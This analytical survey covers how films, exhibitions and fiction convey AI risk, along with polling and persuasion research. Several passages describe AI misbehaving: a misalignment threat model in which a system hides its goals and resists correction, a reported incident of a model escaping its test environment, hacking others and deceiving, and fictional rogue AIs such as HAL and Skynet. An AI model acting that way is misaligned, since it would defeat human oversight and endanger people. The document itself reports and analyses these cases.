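# Art, exhibitions and fiction as ways of communicating AI risk

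## AI risk and the forms in which art and fiction present it

AI risk is the chance of serious harm from artificial intelligence (AI) systems. The term covers harms that people already suffer, such as losing a job to software, and harms that have not yet occurred, up to human extinction. Writers took up the subject long before governments did. Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.*, which introduced the word "robot", put a revolt of manufactured workers on stage in 1921. In the past decade, researchers and campaigners who worry about advanced AI have begun to make films, exhibitions and stories, hoping to change what the public and officials think. It is hard to establish whether these works have that effect, because many steps separate a film's release from a vote in a legislature.

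### The main threat models

People who study AI risk often state their worries as threat models. A threat model describes who or what would cause a harm, by which steps, and what would stop it. Most of the debate is about five threat models.

- Misuse is deliberate harm by people. Somebody uses a capable system to break into a power grid, say, or to get through the difficult steps of making a pathogen. Developers try to prevent this by training systems to refuse and by limiting who has access.
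- Misalignment means that an AI system pursues goals that its makers or users did not intend. In the severe version the system is capable enough to hide those goals and resist correction, and people lose control of it. The worry is greatest for superintelligence, AI far better than people at nearly all mental work. Proposed safeguards include tests that expose the wrong goals early and a reliable way of shutting the system down.
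- A race between companies or states needs no villain. Each side fears that a rival will get ahead, so each tests less, and hands more decisions to machines, than it would if the others held back. An agreement that all sides could verify would ease the pressure.
- Gradual loss of human influence could come about even if every system did what its owner wanted. People pass work, management and administration to AI one task at a time, until firms and governments no longer depend on people and have less reason to heed them. It is hard to say what would stop this, since no single step looks worth refusing.
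- Present harms include lost jobs, fraud with cloned voices and wrongful arrests after a mistaken face match. Here the remedies are mostly familiar ones, such as labour policy and liability law, and the argument is about scale.

The models overlap. For instance, a race makes misalignment more likely because hurried developers have less time to look for it. On some accounts, all but the last can grow into an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of permanent loss of humanity's power over its future.

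Experts and the public weigh the dangers of AI differently. Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,110 members of the public and 119 academic AI experts for *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*. Each participant rated a random 15 of 71 statements about AI's future, such as "AI creates many jobs" and "AI considers humans as a threat", for likelihood, risk, benefit and overall value. The experts thought the developments more likely, less risky and more beneficial than the public did, and they gave risk less weight relative to benefit. The two groups' ratings were close on medical diagnosis and criminal use, and further apart on AI that decides legal cases or takes part in political decisions. The expert sample is small, and academics who work on AI have not necessarily studied its dangers. Still, a frightening film may move its audience's views away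 from those of the average academic expert, so alarm is a poor measure of whether a work has informed people.

### What each form can do

Of these forms, commercial film reaches the most people but is the least closely based on any threat model. A studio needs an antagonist and an ending, so it tends to favour dangers that can be shown as a character. In *The Terminator* (1984), the best-known example, a military computer network called Skynet starts a nuclear war against the people who built it.

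Writers of cautionary fiction start with a threat model and invent characters to illustrate it. *Slaughterbots* (2017), a short film that the computer scientist Stuart Russell made with the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning non-profit, shows swarms of tiny armed drones hunting down students. The drones are autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision. Other writers produce scenarios, which are dated, step-by-step stories of a possible future, offered as a forecast or a warning. Such works can show how a harm unfolds in more detail than a thriller has room for. However, they tend to reach people who already follow the subject, and viewers who know that a campaign paid for the story may discount it.

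A documentary makes claims about the real world that viewers can check. This gives it an authority that fiction lacks, but its makers can also be accused of selective editing. *Coded Bias* (2020), directed by Shalini Kantayya, follows the researcher Joy Buolamwini after she discovers that facial recognition software works badly on dark-skinned faces.

Visitors to an exhibition set their own pace, handle or walk around objects, and talk to staff and each other. The curator can put several threat models in one room. But exhibitions reach a small audience, most of whom chose to come. The Misalignment Museum, which opened in San Francisco in 2023, is laid out as a memorial from a future in which an AI has killed most of humanity and then apologised.

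A single artwork usually shows one thing and leaves the viewer to work out the rest. Reproductions can reach people who would never visit the gallery, though generally without the text that explains the work. Kate Crawford and Vladan Joler's *Anatomy of an AI System* (2018) is a very large diagram of the minerals, labour and data behind one Amazon smart speaker.

### From a work to a policy

If a work of art or fiction about AI risk changes what a government does, it normally does so by first influencing the public. The work makes AI more salient to the people who see or read it, meaning that it comes to mind more readily. Their beliefs about the risk may then change, followed by their policy preferences, and officials may act on those preferences. A work can also influence officials directly, since presidents and ministers watch films too, and an official who is moved by one can act without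 waiting for the public.

Each link needs its own kind of evidence. Ticket sales, viewing figures and visitor counts measure how many people a work reached, but not what they took away from it. People who pay to see a documentary about dangerous AI were probably worried beforehand, so a poll in which viewers are more worried than non-viewers is weak evidence of the documentary's effect.

Pollsters measure salience by asking people to name the country's most important problem, or to rank AI against other issues. Researchers can also count news stories and web searches. Any of these measures can rise without a change in opinion, because people may think about AI more often without thinking about it differently.

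Survey experiments, in which researchers randomly give people different material or question orders, are the best way to measure effects on beliefs. If half of the participants watch a film scene and the other half watch something unrelated, a difference in their answers larger than chance would produce comes from the scene. These experiments cannot reproduce ordinary life, because participants do not choose the film, often see only a few minutes of it, and usually answer questions straight afterwards, when any effect is likely to be strongest.

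A before-and-after study avoids that artificiality, but it questions people before and after an event without random assignment, so other causes may explain the change. The yearly survey of Americans by Pew Research Center, a polling organisation in Washington, illustrates the difficulty. Pew asks whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. The "more concerned" share was 37% in 2021 and 38% in 2022, rose to 52% in 2023, and has stayed between 50% and 52% since. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the chatbot ChatGPT came into mass use, hundreds of researchers and executives signed a statement on the risk of extinction from AI, and a *Mission: Impossible* film with a rogue AI as its villain opened in cinemas. The survey results can't show how much each of these contributed to the 14-point rise. Question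 wording also complicates comparisons with 2021. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, an article for the data site Our World in Data, notes that Pew's 2021 question included a short definition and used the phrase "artificial intelligence computer programs".

A flat national poll does not prove that a film had no effect. If a film reached a tenth of American adults and made its viewers ten percentage points more likely to call themselves more concerned than excited about AI, both generous assumptions, the national figure would rise by only one point. The June 2026 survey by Pew Research Center (2026) had 3,488 participants and a margin of error of 1.8 points, and the margin for the difference between two such surveys is about 2.5 points. With the same reach, the film would have to shift its viewers by about 25 points to show up in the national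 figure. National polls are therefore poorly suited to judging single works, and most evidence of how a work changes beliefs has to come from studies of its audience.

Studies need to ask about policy preferences separately from concern, preferably with questions that state a trade-off. A person newly convinced that AI is dangerous might want a ban, want their own country to build it before a rival does, or conclude that nothing can be done. Measuring only whether a film raised concern does not show which of these reactions followed.

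The last link, the effect on what officials do, is a subject for historians more than pollsters. The useful records are diaries, minutes, letters and drafts of speeches or laws. Minutes and diaries are written at the time, whereas an official writing a memoir twenty years later may embellish the story. Even a diary entry about a distressing film shows only how its writer felt that evening. To connect the film to a decision, a historian would want to see the official's position change after the viewing, and to know what advisers, allies and voters were pressing for in the same weeks.

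### Public concern in late 2026

Warnings about AI now reach a public that is already uneasy, at least in the United States. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports an AP-NORC Center poll of 2,140 adults, conducted from 24 to 28 September 2026 with a margin of error of 2.9 points. Sixty-four per cent said that AI in the US was developing too quickly, 8% said too slowly, and about a quarter thought the pace was right. About eight in ten said that keeping AI under human control should be an extremely or very important priority for the government, and about as many said the same of protecting workers.

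Other pollsters get different numbers but the same overall result. Roser compared five recent surveys that drew their participants at random, and in all five the negative answers outnumbered the positive ones. He excluded polls that anybody could sign up for because they can be misleading. In one, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth, compared with 3% when Pew put the same question to a randomly recruited panel. The results also depend on how the question is worded. Pew offers a middle answer, which 37% chose in June 2026, leaving only 9% more excited than concerned. When Quinnipiac University asked in March whether AI would do more harm or more good, 55% chose more harm and 34% more good. In the most recent of the five surveys, which Ipsos ran from 9 to 13 October for ABC News and *The Washington Post*, 17% called AI extremely bad for society and 2% extremely good.

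The worry extends to extinction, though how far is less certain than headlines suggest. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, 38% of Americans were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". Roser takes the combined 73% to mean that most Americans believe in such a risk. That is a fair reading, but the loose wording "could potentially" sets a low bar, and the answers don't show how likely people think the threat is. Asked which concerned them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents. This suggests that Americans worry more about misuse than about the rebellious machines of films.

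In an interview for Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), an Associated Press report on the AP-NORC poll, a truck driver in rural Minnesota said that his chief worry was losing his job to self-driving trucks. He then brought up *The Terminator*, said that "people relate to that", and added that he could do nothing to control where AI was going. The film had given him a picture of the danger alongside his practical worry, but one anecdote is not enough to establish whether it had contributed to that worry.

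Concern has also become more partisan. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned in 2023 that AI would cause the end of humanity. By 2026, the figures were 61% and 44%. YouGov's participants come from a panel that people join themselves, the type of sample that Roser left out, but the AP-NORC poll shows a party gap in the same direction, with 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thinking development was too fast. A film that affected everyone alike could not by itself have produced that split. Political cues are a likelier cause, though the two groups may instead have seen different things or interpreted the same things differently.

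Warnings in the news do not change the answers to every poll question either. Quinnipiac's September poll came soon after a spate of warnings about rogue AI agents, but 53% of respondents expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, almost the same share as in March. In Britain, YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reported growing worry after a week of similar warnings, though a before-and-after comparison cannot rule out other causes.

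The majorities on policy are larger still. Quinnipiac found that 86% would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. Given four options on pace, 47% wanted companies to slow down and 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* likewise reported that Americans wanted AI slowed rather than stopped. Navigator Research, a polling group that also issues guidance on political messages, reported in *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that 66% wanted more regulation, up six points since December 2025, and 12% wanted less. Among Republicans, 61% wanted more. Yet in YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), which polled people from 18 to 21 September, 29%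 of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. The two samples differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that many people want rules without first being persuaded of a grave danger.

Public support is thin because AI is a low priority for many people. Navigator Research found that more Americans than before wanted the president and Congress to prioritise AI, but it still came behind inflation and the economy. President Trump has resisted calls to slow development, citing competition with China, and according to Labow 31% of adults approve of his handling of AI. His low approval has not given the Democrats a clear advantage. Twenty-three per cent trust the Democrats to handle AI better and 21% the Republicans, while 39% trust neither party to do a good job, so a voter who puts AI first has no obvious way to vote on it.

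## How stories and warnings change judgements of risk

Campaigners who make a film about AI hope to persuade people who would never read a report. Psychologists have tested for decades whether such works persuade people, mostly with health campaigns and dramas about prejudice, and their experiments give a rough idea of what a work about AI risk could achieve. More recently, researchers have tested warnings about AI directly, but these tests are few, and many of the people who ran them wanted the public to worry more.

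### How a story gets past objections

Suppose a campaigner hands a sceptic a leaflet arguing that autonomous weapons are dangerous, so that her purpose is obvious. According to Oschatz and Marker (2020), in *Long-term Persuasive Effects in Narrative Communication Research*, people who feel pushed to change their minds usually resist, typically by thinking of counterarguments. The sceptic reads that cheap drones could choose their own targets, and immediately thinks that jammers or flat batteries could stop them.

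A film can weaken viewers' resistance to its message in several ways. Rahmani, Montano and colleagues (2025) point out in *The persuasive effects of narrative entertainment* that people will watch an entertaining story whose message they would otherwise avoid. Viewers may then experience narrative transportation, becoming so absorbed in the story that they lose track of their surroundings. Absorbed viewers have little attention left for objections, may not notice that anyone is trying to persuade them, and would rather not spoil the film by arguing with it. They may also identify with a character, seeing events from that character's position and taking that character's side. Viewers who feel close to a character are readier to accept a message that clashes with their own views, and they may copy the behaviour of a character who does well in the plot. Finally, a film's images can make a risk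 seem more likely. People tend to judge how likely something is by how easily an example comes to mind (the availability heuristic), and a scene of drones hunting students is easier to recall than a paragraph about target selection.

All of this is plausible, but researchers have measured little of it well. Oschatz and Marker pooled the few experiments that had measured transportation, or absorption in a story. People who received a story were more absorbed than people who received a plain argument, and the more absorbed people were slightly more persuaded. The story's total advantage was 0.14 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers spread), and absorption accounted for about 0.01 of those 0.14 standard deviations. When the experimenters questioned participants again later, they detected no contribution from absorption. With so few experiments, the calculation does not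 refute the theory, but it gives little support to the common assumption that absorption explains most of a story's persuasive effect.

### How large the effect is and how long it lasts

Rahmani and colleagues combined 77 experimental comparisons, covering 24,380 participants in 12 countries. In 63 of them, researchers randomly assigned people to a film, television or radio story or to a control group that received nothing or an unrelated programme. On average, audiences moved 0.24 standard deviations towards the story's message, enough to take a person from the 50th percentile to about the 59th. The effect was 0.32 on beliefs, 0.28 on attitudes and 0.21 on behaviour. Stories written to persuade did no better than ordinary entertainment, but the two dealt with different subjects, so the comparison is rough.

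An earlier meta-analysis, *Meta-analytic evidence for the persuasive effect of narratives* (Braddock and Dillard, 2016), found larger effects, with correlations of 0.17 for beliefs and 0.19 for attitudes, equivalent to roughly 0.35 and 0.39 standard deviations. The difference may partly reflect where the experiments took place, since more of the recent ones were in the field. In the data of Rahmani and colleagues, the average effect was 0.32 in laboratories but 0.11 in field experiments, and the true field effect could be zero. The field figure is probably the better guide to the effect of a released film, because people at home can look at their phones or turn the film off.

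The effect seems to outlast the day of viewing. It averaged 0.27 in measurements taken straight afterwards and 0.20 in those taken more than a day later, sometimes months later. But the two averages come from different experiments, and when researchers question the same people twice, they almost always find that the effect has shrunk. Oschatz and Marker looked only at experiments that measured the effect both immediately and after a delay of one to 180 days. The advantage of a story over a non-narrative message was 0.14 at first and 0.16 later. The story's own effect may still have faded, because the gap would stay the same if the effects of both messages declined by the same amount. Oschatz and Marker favour this interpretation.

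It is less clear that stories persuade better than good arguments. Rahmani and colleagues found only 14 comparisons between a story and a non-narrative message with the same information, and the difference was not statistically significant. In *The differential impact of statistical and narrative evidence* (2015), a meta-analysis for designers of health campaigns, statistics influenced beliefs and attitudes more than stories did, but stories influenced intentions more. The medium may matter too. *Impact of narratives on persuasion in health communication* (2015), which covers 25 studies, reports a small overall effect that came from audio and video. Printed stories had no significant effect, which is discouraging for people who write scenarios about AI. Rahmani and colleagues suspect that the main advantage of stories is that they attract large and varied audiences. If so, a cautionary film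 about AI loses most of that advantage when only people who are already worried watch it.

Very little of this research concerns salience, the first link between a work and a policy. Only four of the studies Rahmani and colleagues collected tested whether a story made people give an issue higher priority. The average effect was 0.16, with a margin of error wide enough to include no effect or a small negative one.

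### The dystopian-fiction experiments

*It's the End of the World and They Know It* (Jones and Paris, 2018) describes three experiments that tested whether dystopian fiction, which is set in a dark and oppressive imagined society, can change people's political judgements about the real world. The stories were not about AI. Jones and Paris, both political scientists, wanted their colleagues to take fiction seriously. Before the experiments, they asked students in focus groups why the genre appealed to them.

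In the first experiment, 272 adults recruited online were split at random into three groups. One read a passage from *The Hunger Games* and watched scenes from the film, another did the same with *Divergent*, and the third saw nothing. In both stories young heroes rebel against a cruel elite. Participants then rated, on a 100-point slider, how justified various actions would be against an unjust government. The average for violent protest was 12 in the group that had seen nothing, 20 after *The Hunger Games* and 18 after *Divergent*. For armed rebellion the averages were 13, 22 and 24. The two researchers described the increases as about eight percentage points in an article for Good Authority, a site where political scientists explain their research. These are points on the slider, and do not mean that eight per cent more people approved of violence.

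The other two experiments, with about 700 college-age participants, were designed to rule out simpler explanations. Violence alone did not produce the effect, since clips from the *Fast and the Furious* films, which are violent but not about oppression, caused no significant change. Reading and watching news about real oppression, the Thai anti-government protests of 2013 and 2014, also barely changed participants' ratings. Those who had *The Hunger Games* instead rated violent protest seven points higher than those who got the news. Compared with the group that saw nothing, however, *The Hunger Games* raised the ratings for violent protest and armed rebellion by only about five points each, which could be due to chance.

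Across the three experiments, support for civil disobedience was almost the same with and without the story (73 and 74). The story also did not reduce trust in politicians or people's intention to take part in politics, contrary to the common belief that dark fiction makes its audience cynical. It did affect people's judgement of whether violence against a tyrant can be right, which is what its plot dramatises. By the same logic, a film in which the hero blows up a rogue machine might make sabotage look more justified without increasing support for a safety regulator, but nobody has tested this.

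Jones and Paris also found that people who already knew *The Hunger Games* rated violent action about eight points higher, whichever group they were in. The earlier exposure could have had a lasting effect, or it could equally be that people who are more tolerant of rebellion choose such stories. The data cannot distinguish between these explanations.

### Tests of warnings about AI

The Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns to reduce existential risks, wanted to know whether existing articles and videos made people more aware that AI could cause human extinction. Its researcher Alexia Georgiadis ran ten online surveys of 50 American or Dutch adults. Participants estimated the chance that AI would cause extinction within a century, read or watched one item, and estimated again. The average estimate rose from 13.5% to 20.3%, and videos had more effect than articles. Participants also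 listed the events they thought most likely to cause extinction. Depending on the item, 26% to 64% moved AI up their list or added it afterwards.

There are two reasons to discount these figures. First, there was no control group, so nobody can tell how much of the rise came from the material and how much from the situation. People who answer the same question before and after a frightening video can guess what the researcher hopes to see. Second, in measuring awareness, Georgiadis counted every rise as a success but grouped falls with no change. Some people's answers vary for no particular reason, so a video unrelated to AI would also have scored some successes. The surveys ended with the second set of questions, so they do not show whether the higher estimates lasted.

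An informal survey of about 570 Americans shows how noisy people's estimates of AI risk are. Two people who had compiled arguments for AI risk on a public wiki ran it, mainly to see whether the arguments they found weak would also fail to persuade the public. Participants estimated the chance that advanced AI would cause extinction or take away most of humanity's power, read one of eleven arguments, rated how compelling it was, and estimated again. One argument was a decoy, which had the same heading as the others, presenting it as a reason why AI might threaten humanity, but claimed only that AI might contribute to music production. Participants rated it the third most compelling of the eleven.

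In the main round, with 500 people, 20% raised their estimate after reading, 15% lowered it and 65% did not change it. The genuine arguments raised the average by about 1.3 percentage points, far less than the seven points in the Existential Risk Observatory's surveys. In a first round of 40 people, each argument had counterarguments printed beneath it, and 21 people lowered their estimate, 7 raised it and 12 did not change it. That is too small a sample to support much of a conclusion, but the result matters to filmmakers because people who see a film that leaves out the counterarguments may then read them in the reviews.

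Arguments about ordinary human activity getting out of control, for instance through catastrophic tools or the speed of change, raised estimates of risk the most. Arguments about hostile new agents raised them less, which fits Quinnipiac's later finding that more Americans fear people using AI to do harm than fear autonomous agents. An appeal to expert opinion raised them least.

Individual victims alarm people more than statistics do. To advise people who try to raise concern about AI, an honours student and her colleagues gave 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia a short story about one harm from AI, such as a wrongful match by facial recognition, a deepfake, a harmful chatbot or a chemical weapon. Half of the versions followed a single victim and half gave the scale of the problem in figures. Concern rose after every story, but significantly more after those with an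 identifiable victim. Participants also found those stories more vivid, and in the team's analysis vividness explained the difference.

The most compelling story, about a person killed or injured by a nerve agent that AI had designed, was the only one set in a hypothetical future. So the technique does not depend on a harm that has already happened, which matters for existential risks. It can also mislead, because a vivid victim raises concern whether the danger is likely or remote. The team acknowledged that the television series *Chernobyl* may have raised too much concern about nuclear power in this way.

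Fear appeals try to persuade people by showing them a threat. Psychologists generally expect them to work best when they also offer an effective response, because people who see no way out may cope with the fear by dismissing the message. Johanna, a master's student at Oxford with a grant from Lightspeed Grants, tested this idea on AI. She randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to a control group or to read one of three articles. All three explained that advanced AI could be catastrophic through misuse or misalignment. One focused on the danger, one stressed promising work to reduce it, and one moved from fear to hope.

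The frightening article raised both perceived risk and support for a six-month pause in AI development the most. On a scale from 1 to 7, 9% of its readers rated the existential risk extremely high, against 2% of the control group, and the share who rated it extremely low was a third of the control group's. All three articles raised support for regulation by a federal agency, and the differences between them were not significant. The hopeful article had a slight lead, apparently because its readers found it more credible and thought that regulation would work. Extra alarm may therefore not help a campaigner who wants regulation.

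Johanna asked for caution about the results because she had tested many outcomes without firm hypotheses. She also used only one article for each tone, so some other feature of the hopeful article might explain its results. Hers is still the only one of these tests to compare different emotional tones with a control group and to measure views on risk, regulation and a pause separately.

In the most recent experiment, *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested whether describing AI in human terms, as a thing that thinks and decides, distorts readers' beliefs about it. Between January and May 2026 they gave American participants seven or eight pages about AI and questioned them before and after, keeping 815 responses for analysis. Changing the wording made little or no difference. The researchers were not trying to raise concern,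 but to check that a single sitting could change anyone's views at all, they gave another group, called "Doomsday", extracts from three articles about catastrophic risks. One passage compared the power of AI with that of nuclear weapons.

After reading the Doomsday extracts, the 97 participants had a lower opinion of AI's effect on society. The evidence for this change was overwhelming, with a Bayes factor (how many times better the data fit a real change than no change) of about 147,000. The participants also had less faith in safety testing, with a Bayes factor of 37. Their views on whether users or developers should answer for harm done by AI did not shift, and neither did their expectations about AI replacing human work. The evidence was inconclusive on whether their views had changed about humans losing control of AI, which is the threat the extracts describe.

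The finding on safety testing is less certain than the one on society. Hou and colleagues asked different questions about safety testing before and after the reading, in the same order for everyone, so part of the change may come from the questions. The question about society was identical both times. The Doomsday readers also described a chatbot in more human terms when they wrote about it afterwards, but the evidence for this is weak (a Bayes factor of 2.7).

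### Near harms and extinction

Campaigners disagree about whether to talk about extinction. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that campaigners should lead with harms people can picture in their own lives. Two of the four authors work for the Seismic Foundation, which campaigns on AI risk, and the others work for a campaign agency and a think tank. They take the existential danger seriously, but argue that people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and struggle to engage with a danger unlike anything they have experienced. They think worry about jobs and children could create demand for regulation that would also reduce the larger risks. They explain the success of *The Day After*, the 1983 television film about nuclear war, by noting that many of its viewers remembered bombed cities.

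A survey of 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025 compared 18 short messages, three on each of six themes. Each participant saw four messages at a time, chose the most and least compelling, and repeated this 15 times. Messages about jobs came first, followed by those about children. Weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, inequality and mental health did worse, and existential risk came last. It was the worst or second-worst theme in most groups, though 18- to 24-year-olds placed it fourth.

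This method is good at ranking messages because participants cannot call everything important. But a message that ranks last may still persuade people, and the survey did not measure opinions before and after. People also may not act on the messages they find compelling. The decoy about music production did well on the question of which messages were compelling, and in the Seismic Foundation's own focus groups, people who cared deeply about jobs seldom connected the worry with politics and tended to think it was up to them to retrain. The foundation had also argued for focusing on near harms before the test confirmed its view, and it chose the wording of all 18 messages.

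Ten months later, another group of researchers found that the frightening messages could work when they followed more familiar concerns. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of focus groups with conservative and liberal men and women, held in late July and in August. In a dial test, participants turn a dial up or down as they listen, so that researchers can see which lines work. The most successful script began with present problems such as jobs, data centres and harm to children, moved on to emerging problems and then catastrophic ones, and ended with specific regulations. Engagious had expected this order to work because it thought familiar worries would make the unfamiliar ones more credible.

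The researchers had not expected the first version of the script to fail at the third step. It relied on warnings from Elon Musk and the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, which convinced liberals fairly well but not conservatives. Between the two rounds, the full story of an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, came out. According to the new script, an OpenAI model had escaped from its test environment, hacked others and engaged in deception. Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified. When this story replaced the executives' warnings, participants no longer saw talk of catastrophic risk as scaremongering. They also began to mention *The Terminator*, *2001: A Space Odyssey* and other films, although the new script itself mentioned Hollywood and science fiction.

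Dial tests are a tool for improving scripts, and Engagious gives neither the number of participants nor the name of its client. The second round also differed in other wording, so the incident may not account for all of the improvement. The result is still consistent with the Seismic Foundation's survey. Trippenbach and colleagues tested extinction against jobs, whereas Engagious put jobs first and extinction later, and used a real event to connect them. Both results suggest that a bare warning of extinction is a poor way to begin.

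They differ on whether campaigners need to mention extinction at all, and one of Engagious' findings supports the Seismic Foundation's position. In the first round, participants supported the six proposed policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe. The policies included testing by the Department of Energy and a "kill switch" for use in a crisis. If people already want the rules, the reason to frighten them would be to make AI a higher priority for them, and neither group of researchers measured whether that happens.

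### The Harvard event

The most quotable figures come from the study with the weakest design. On 11 March 2026 Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky, which argues that superintelligence would kill everyone. He spoke for about 13 minutes, the Harvard physicist Greg Kestin questioned and challenged him for 35 minutes, and then the audience asked questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compared anonymous answers given before and after the event. The median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%.

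The median exaggerates the change. Participants chose one of seven ranges, so a few people moving up one range could move the median from the 40–60% range to the next, whose midpoint is 70%. The average rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people whose answers could be matched, 54 did not change their answer, 29 moved up and 6 moved down.

Those 89 were about half of an audience of roughly 180, who had chosen to spend an evening on a book with that title. Before Soares spoke, 93% already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of American voters in a 2023 poll. Another 40 people answered the first survey but not the second. If unconvinced people were more likely to leave early or ignore the second survey, the average shift is too high.

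Without a control group, the study cannot separate the effect of the arguments from the effect of the setting. Outside news is not a serious rival explanation, because little else could have changed people's minds in an hour. But people who have just heard a speaker argue that AI will kill everyone may feel that a higher answer is expected when they see the same question again. Kestin and Soares acknowledge this, and they hoped that anonymity would reduce the pressure. Their likelihood ratio of 3,734 to 1 shows only that upward moves outnumbered downward ones by more than chance would allow. Soares was the speaker and an author of both the book under discussion and the study.

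Among the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Among the ten self-described experts, none raised it and two lowered it. Both groups are small, and people rated their prior knowledge only after the event, when an hour with Soares might have changed their idea of how much they had known. Still, the pattern fits a common finding in persuasion research that people are easiest to persuade on subjects they have thought little about. It also suggests that the same talk would change fewer minds as the arguments become familiar.

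### Feeling that a danger is close

A warning can make a danger feel real to people without changing what they want done about it. For *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built an AI system that helps people write a story about their own lives in an imagined future. In one experiment, with 1,007 Americans, the treatment group used the system to imagine waiting 14 months for a specialist because of cuts to science funding. In the other, with 894 participants, the treatment group imagined a cyberattack on satellites. Control groups read an expert's story on the same issue or used the system to write about something unrelated.

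The system made the danger feel closer to people's own lives than the expert's story did, by 0.36 standard deviations in one experiment and 0.38 in the other. Its effect on policy attitudes was 0.54 for satellite security but only 0.16 for science funding, and when compared with the unrelated writing task, the effect on science funding could have been due to chance. The researchers had expected a larger shift for satellites because the subject is less polarising. They also changed the questions between experiments, so part of the gap may come from better measurement.

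In the science-funding experiment, attitudes changed among people who knew little about the issue but hardly changed among the rest. A few years ago, when few people had a settled view of AI risk, it was probably more like satellite security. As AI risk grows more familiar and the gap between liberals and conservatives widens, it may become more like science funding, and films that make the danger feel close would then change fewer opinions about policy.

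Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Generated Letters from the Future*, found an even wider gap between feeling and action. American parents read about two possible climates in 2050, one after weak action and one after strong action. Some read a factual report, and others read an AI-written letter from 2050 in the voice of either a stranger or their own child. Both letters increased empathy for future generations, but neither had a detectable effect on support for a package of climate policies.

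At the end, parents could give a 50-cent bonus to a tree-planting charity. Those who had read a letter were three or four percentage points more likely to donate than those who had read the report, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The groups may also have differed in patience or interest, because the researchers kept only the 1,654 parents who had opened both futures, and these included more readers of the report than of either letter. But the experiment did include a real decision about money, whereas none of the tests of AI warnings gave participants anything comparable to do, such as signing a petition. Parents who read a letter also thought the better future less likely than readers of the report did, an effect the letters' designers did not intend.

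## What AI films and novels show, and whether they misdescribe the risk

Most of these experiments used material that a researcher had chosen. Outside the laboratory, people's stories about AI come from novelists and film studios, who have been producing them for a century and mainly want to hold an audience. AI researchers often complain that these stories have misled the public about the danger. The complaint is fair for some films but not others, and the people who make it disagree about what an accurate picture would be.

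### A century of stories

The robots in Čapek's *R.U.R.* are made of flesh rather than metal. Centauri Dreams' *Robot at 100* (2021) describes a letter in which Čapek insisted that he had imagined "biological machines". A factory makes them as cheap labour, governments buy them as soldiers, and the company keeps selling them because customers keep ordering them. One of its scientists makes some of the robots more like people, and those robots lead a revolt that leaves only one human alive.

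Isaac Asimov was tired of stories about robots revolting. The robots in his 1940s stories, collected in *I, Robot* (1950), have three built-in laws. They must not harm people or let them come to harm, they must obey people unless that would cause harm, and they must protect themselves unless that conflicts with the other two laws. The plots usually come from these laws going wrong. In "Runaround" (1942), an engineer on Mercury casually orders a robot to fetch selenium from a dangerous pool. The manufacturer has strengthened this robot's self-protection because the robot was expensive, so it circles the pool at the distance where the casual order and the strengthened self-protection balance. The robot isn't hostile, but the engineers will die without the selenium.

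Villainous computers had reached the cinema by the 1950s. The best known is HAL 9000, which runs a spaceship in Stanley Kubrick's *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968) and kills most of the crew. Michigan Public (2023) contrasts HAL with the inventions of Jules Verne and H. G. Wells, which had no desires of their own. In *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970), a computer takes over the world. *The Terminator* gave the hostile computer a body. Later examples include the robot woman of *Ex Machina* (2014), the murderous doll of *M3GAN* (2022) and the Entity, a rogue program that drives the plots of the *Mission: Impossible* films of 2023 and 2025.

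Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal, then at the University of Cambridge, tried to put this material in order. For *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality* (2019), they surveyed 300 works, including non-fiction, and sorted the main ideas into four hopes, each paired with a fear:

- Immortality, the hope of much longer lives, goes with inhumanity, the fear of losing one's identity.
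- Ease, a life free of work, goes with obsolescence, the fear of becoming redundant.
- Gratification is the hope that AI will fulfil people's desires. The matching fear is alienation, in which people no longer need each other.
- Dominance is the hope of using AI to gain power over others, and uprising is the fear that AI will turn against its owners.

In each pair, control links the hope to the fear. For example, an army of obedient machines could fulfil someone's hope of dominance, but it becomes a threat if the machines stop obeying.

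The pairs match the main threat models only loosely. Uprising is a dramatic form of misalignment, dominance covers misuse, and obsolescence covers both lost jobs and the gradual loss of human influence. The scheme has no separate category for the race between companies or states, perhaps because the race is a reason for building dangerous machines rather than something people hope for or fear from them.

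### Counting the plots

In films where AI poses a catastrophic threat, people usually stop it. The science fiction author Jason Boyd sorted 157 films by outcome for *What 100 Years of Movies Say About the Probability of AI Doom*, and 101 of them had such a threat. The characters averted it in 81, or about four in five. The other 20 ended in what Boyd calls full doom, with humanity extinct, enslaved or permanently under machine rule. In the remaining 56 films, AI caused no catastrophe on that scale, although some of them, such as *Blade Runner*, are bleak in other ways.

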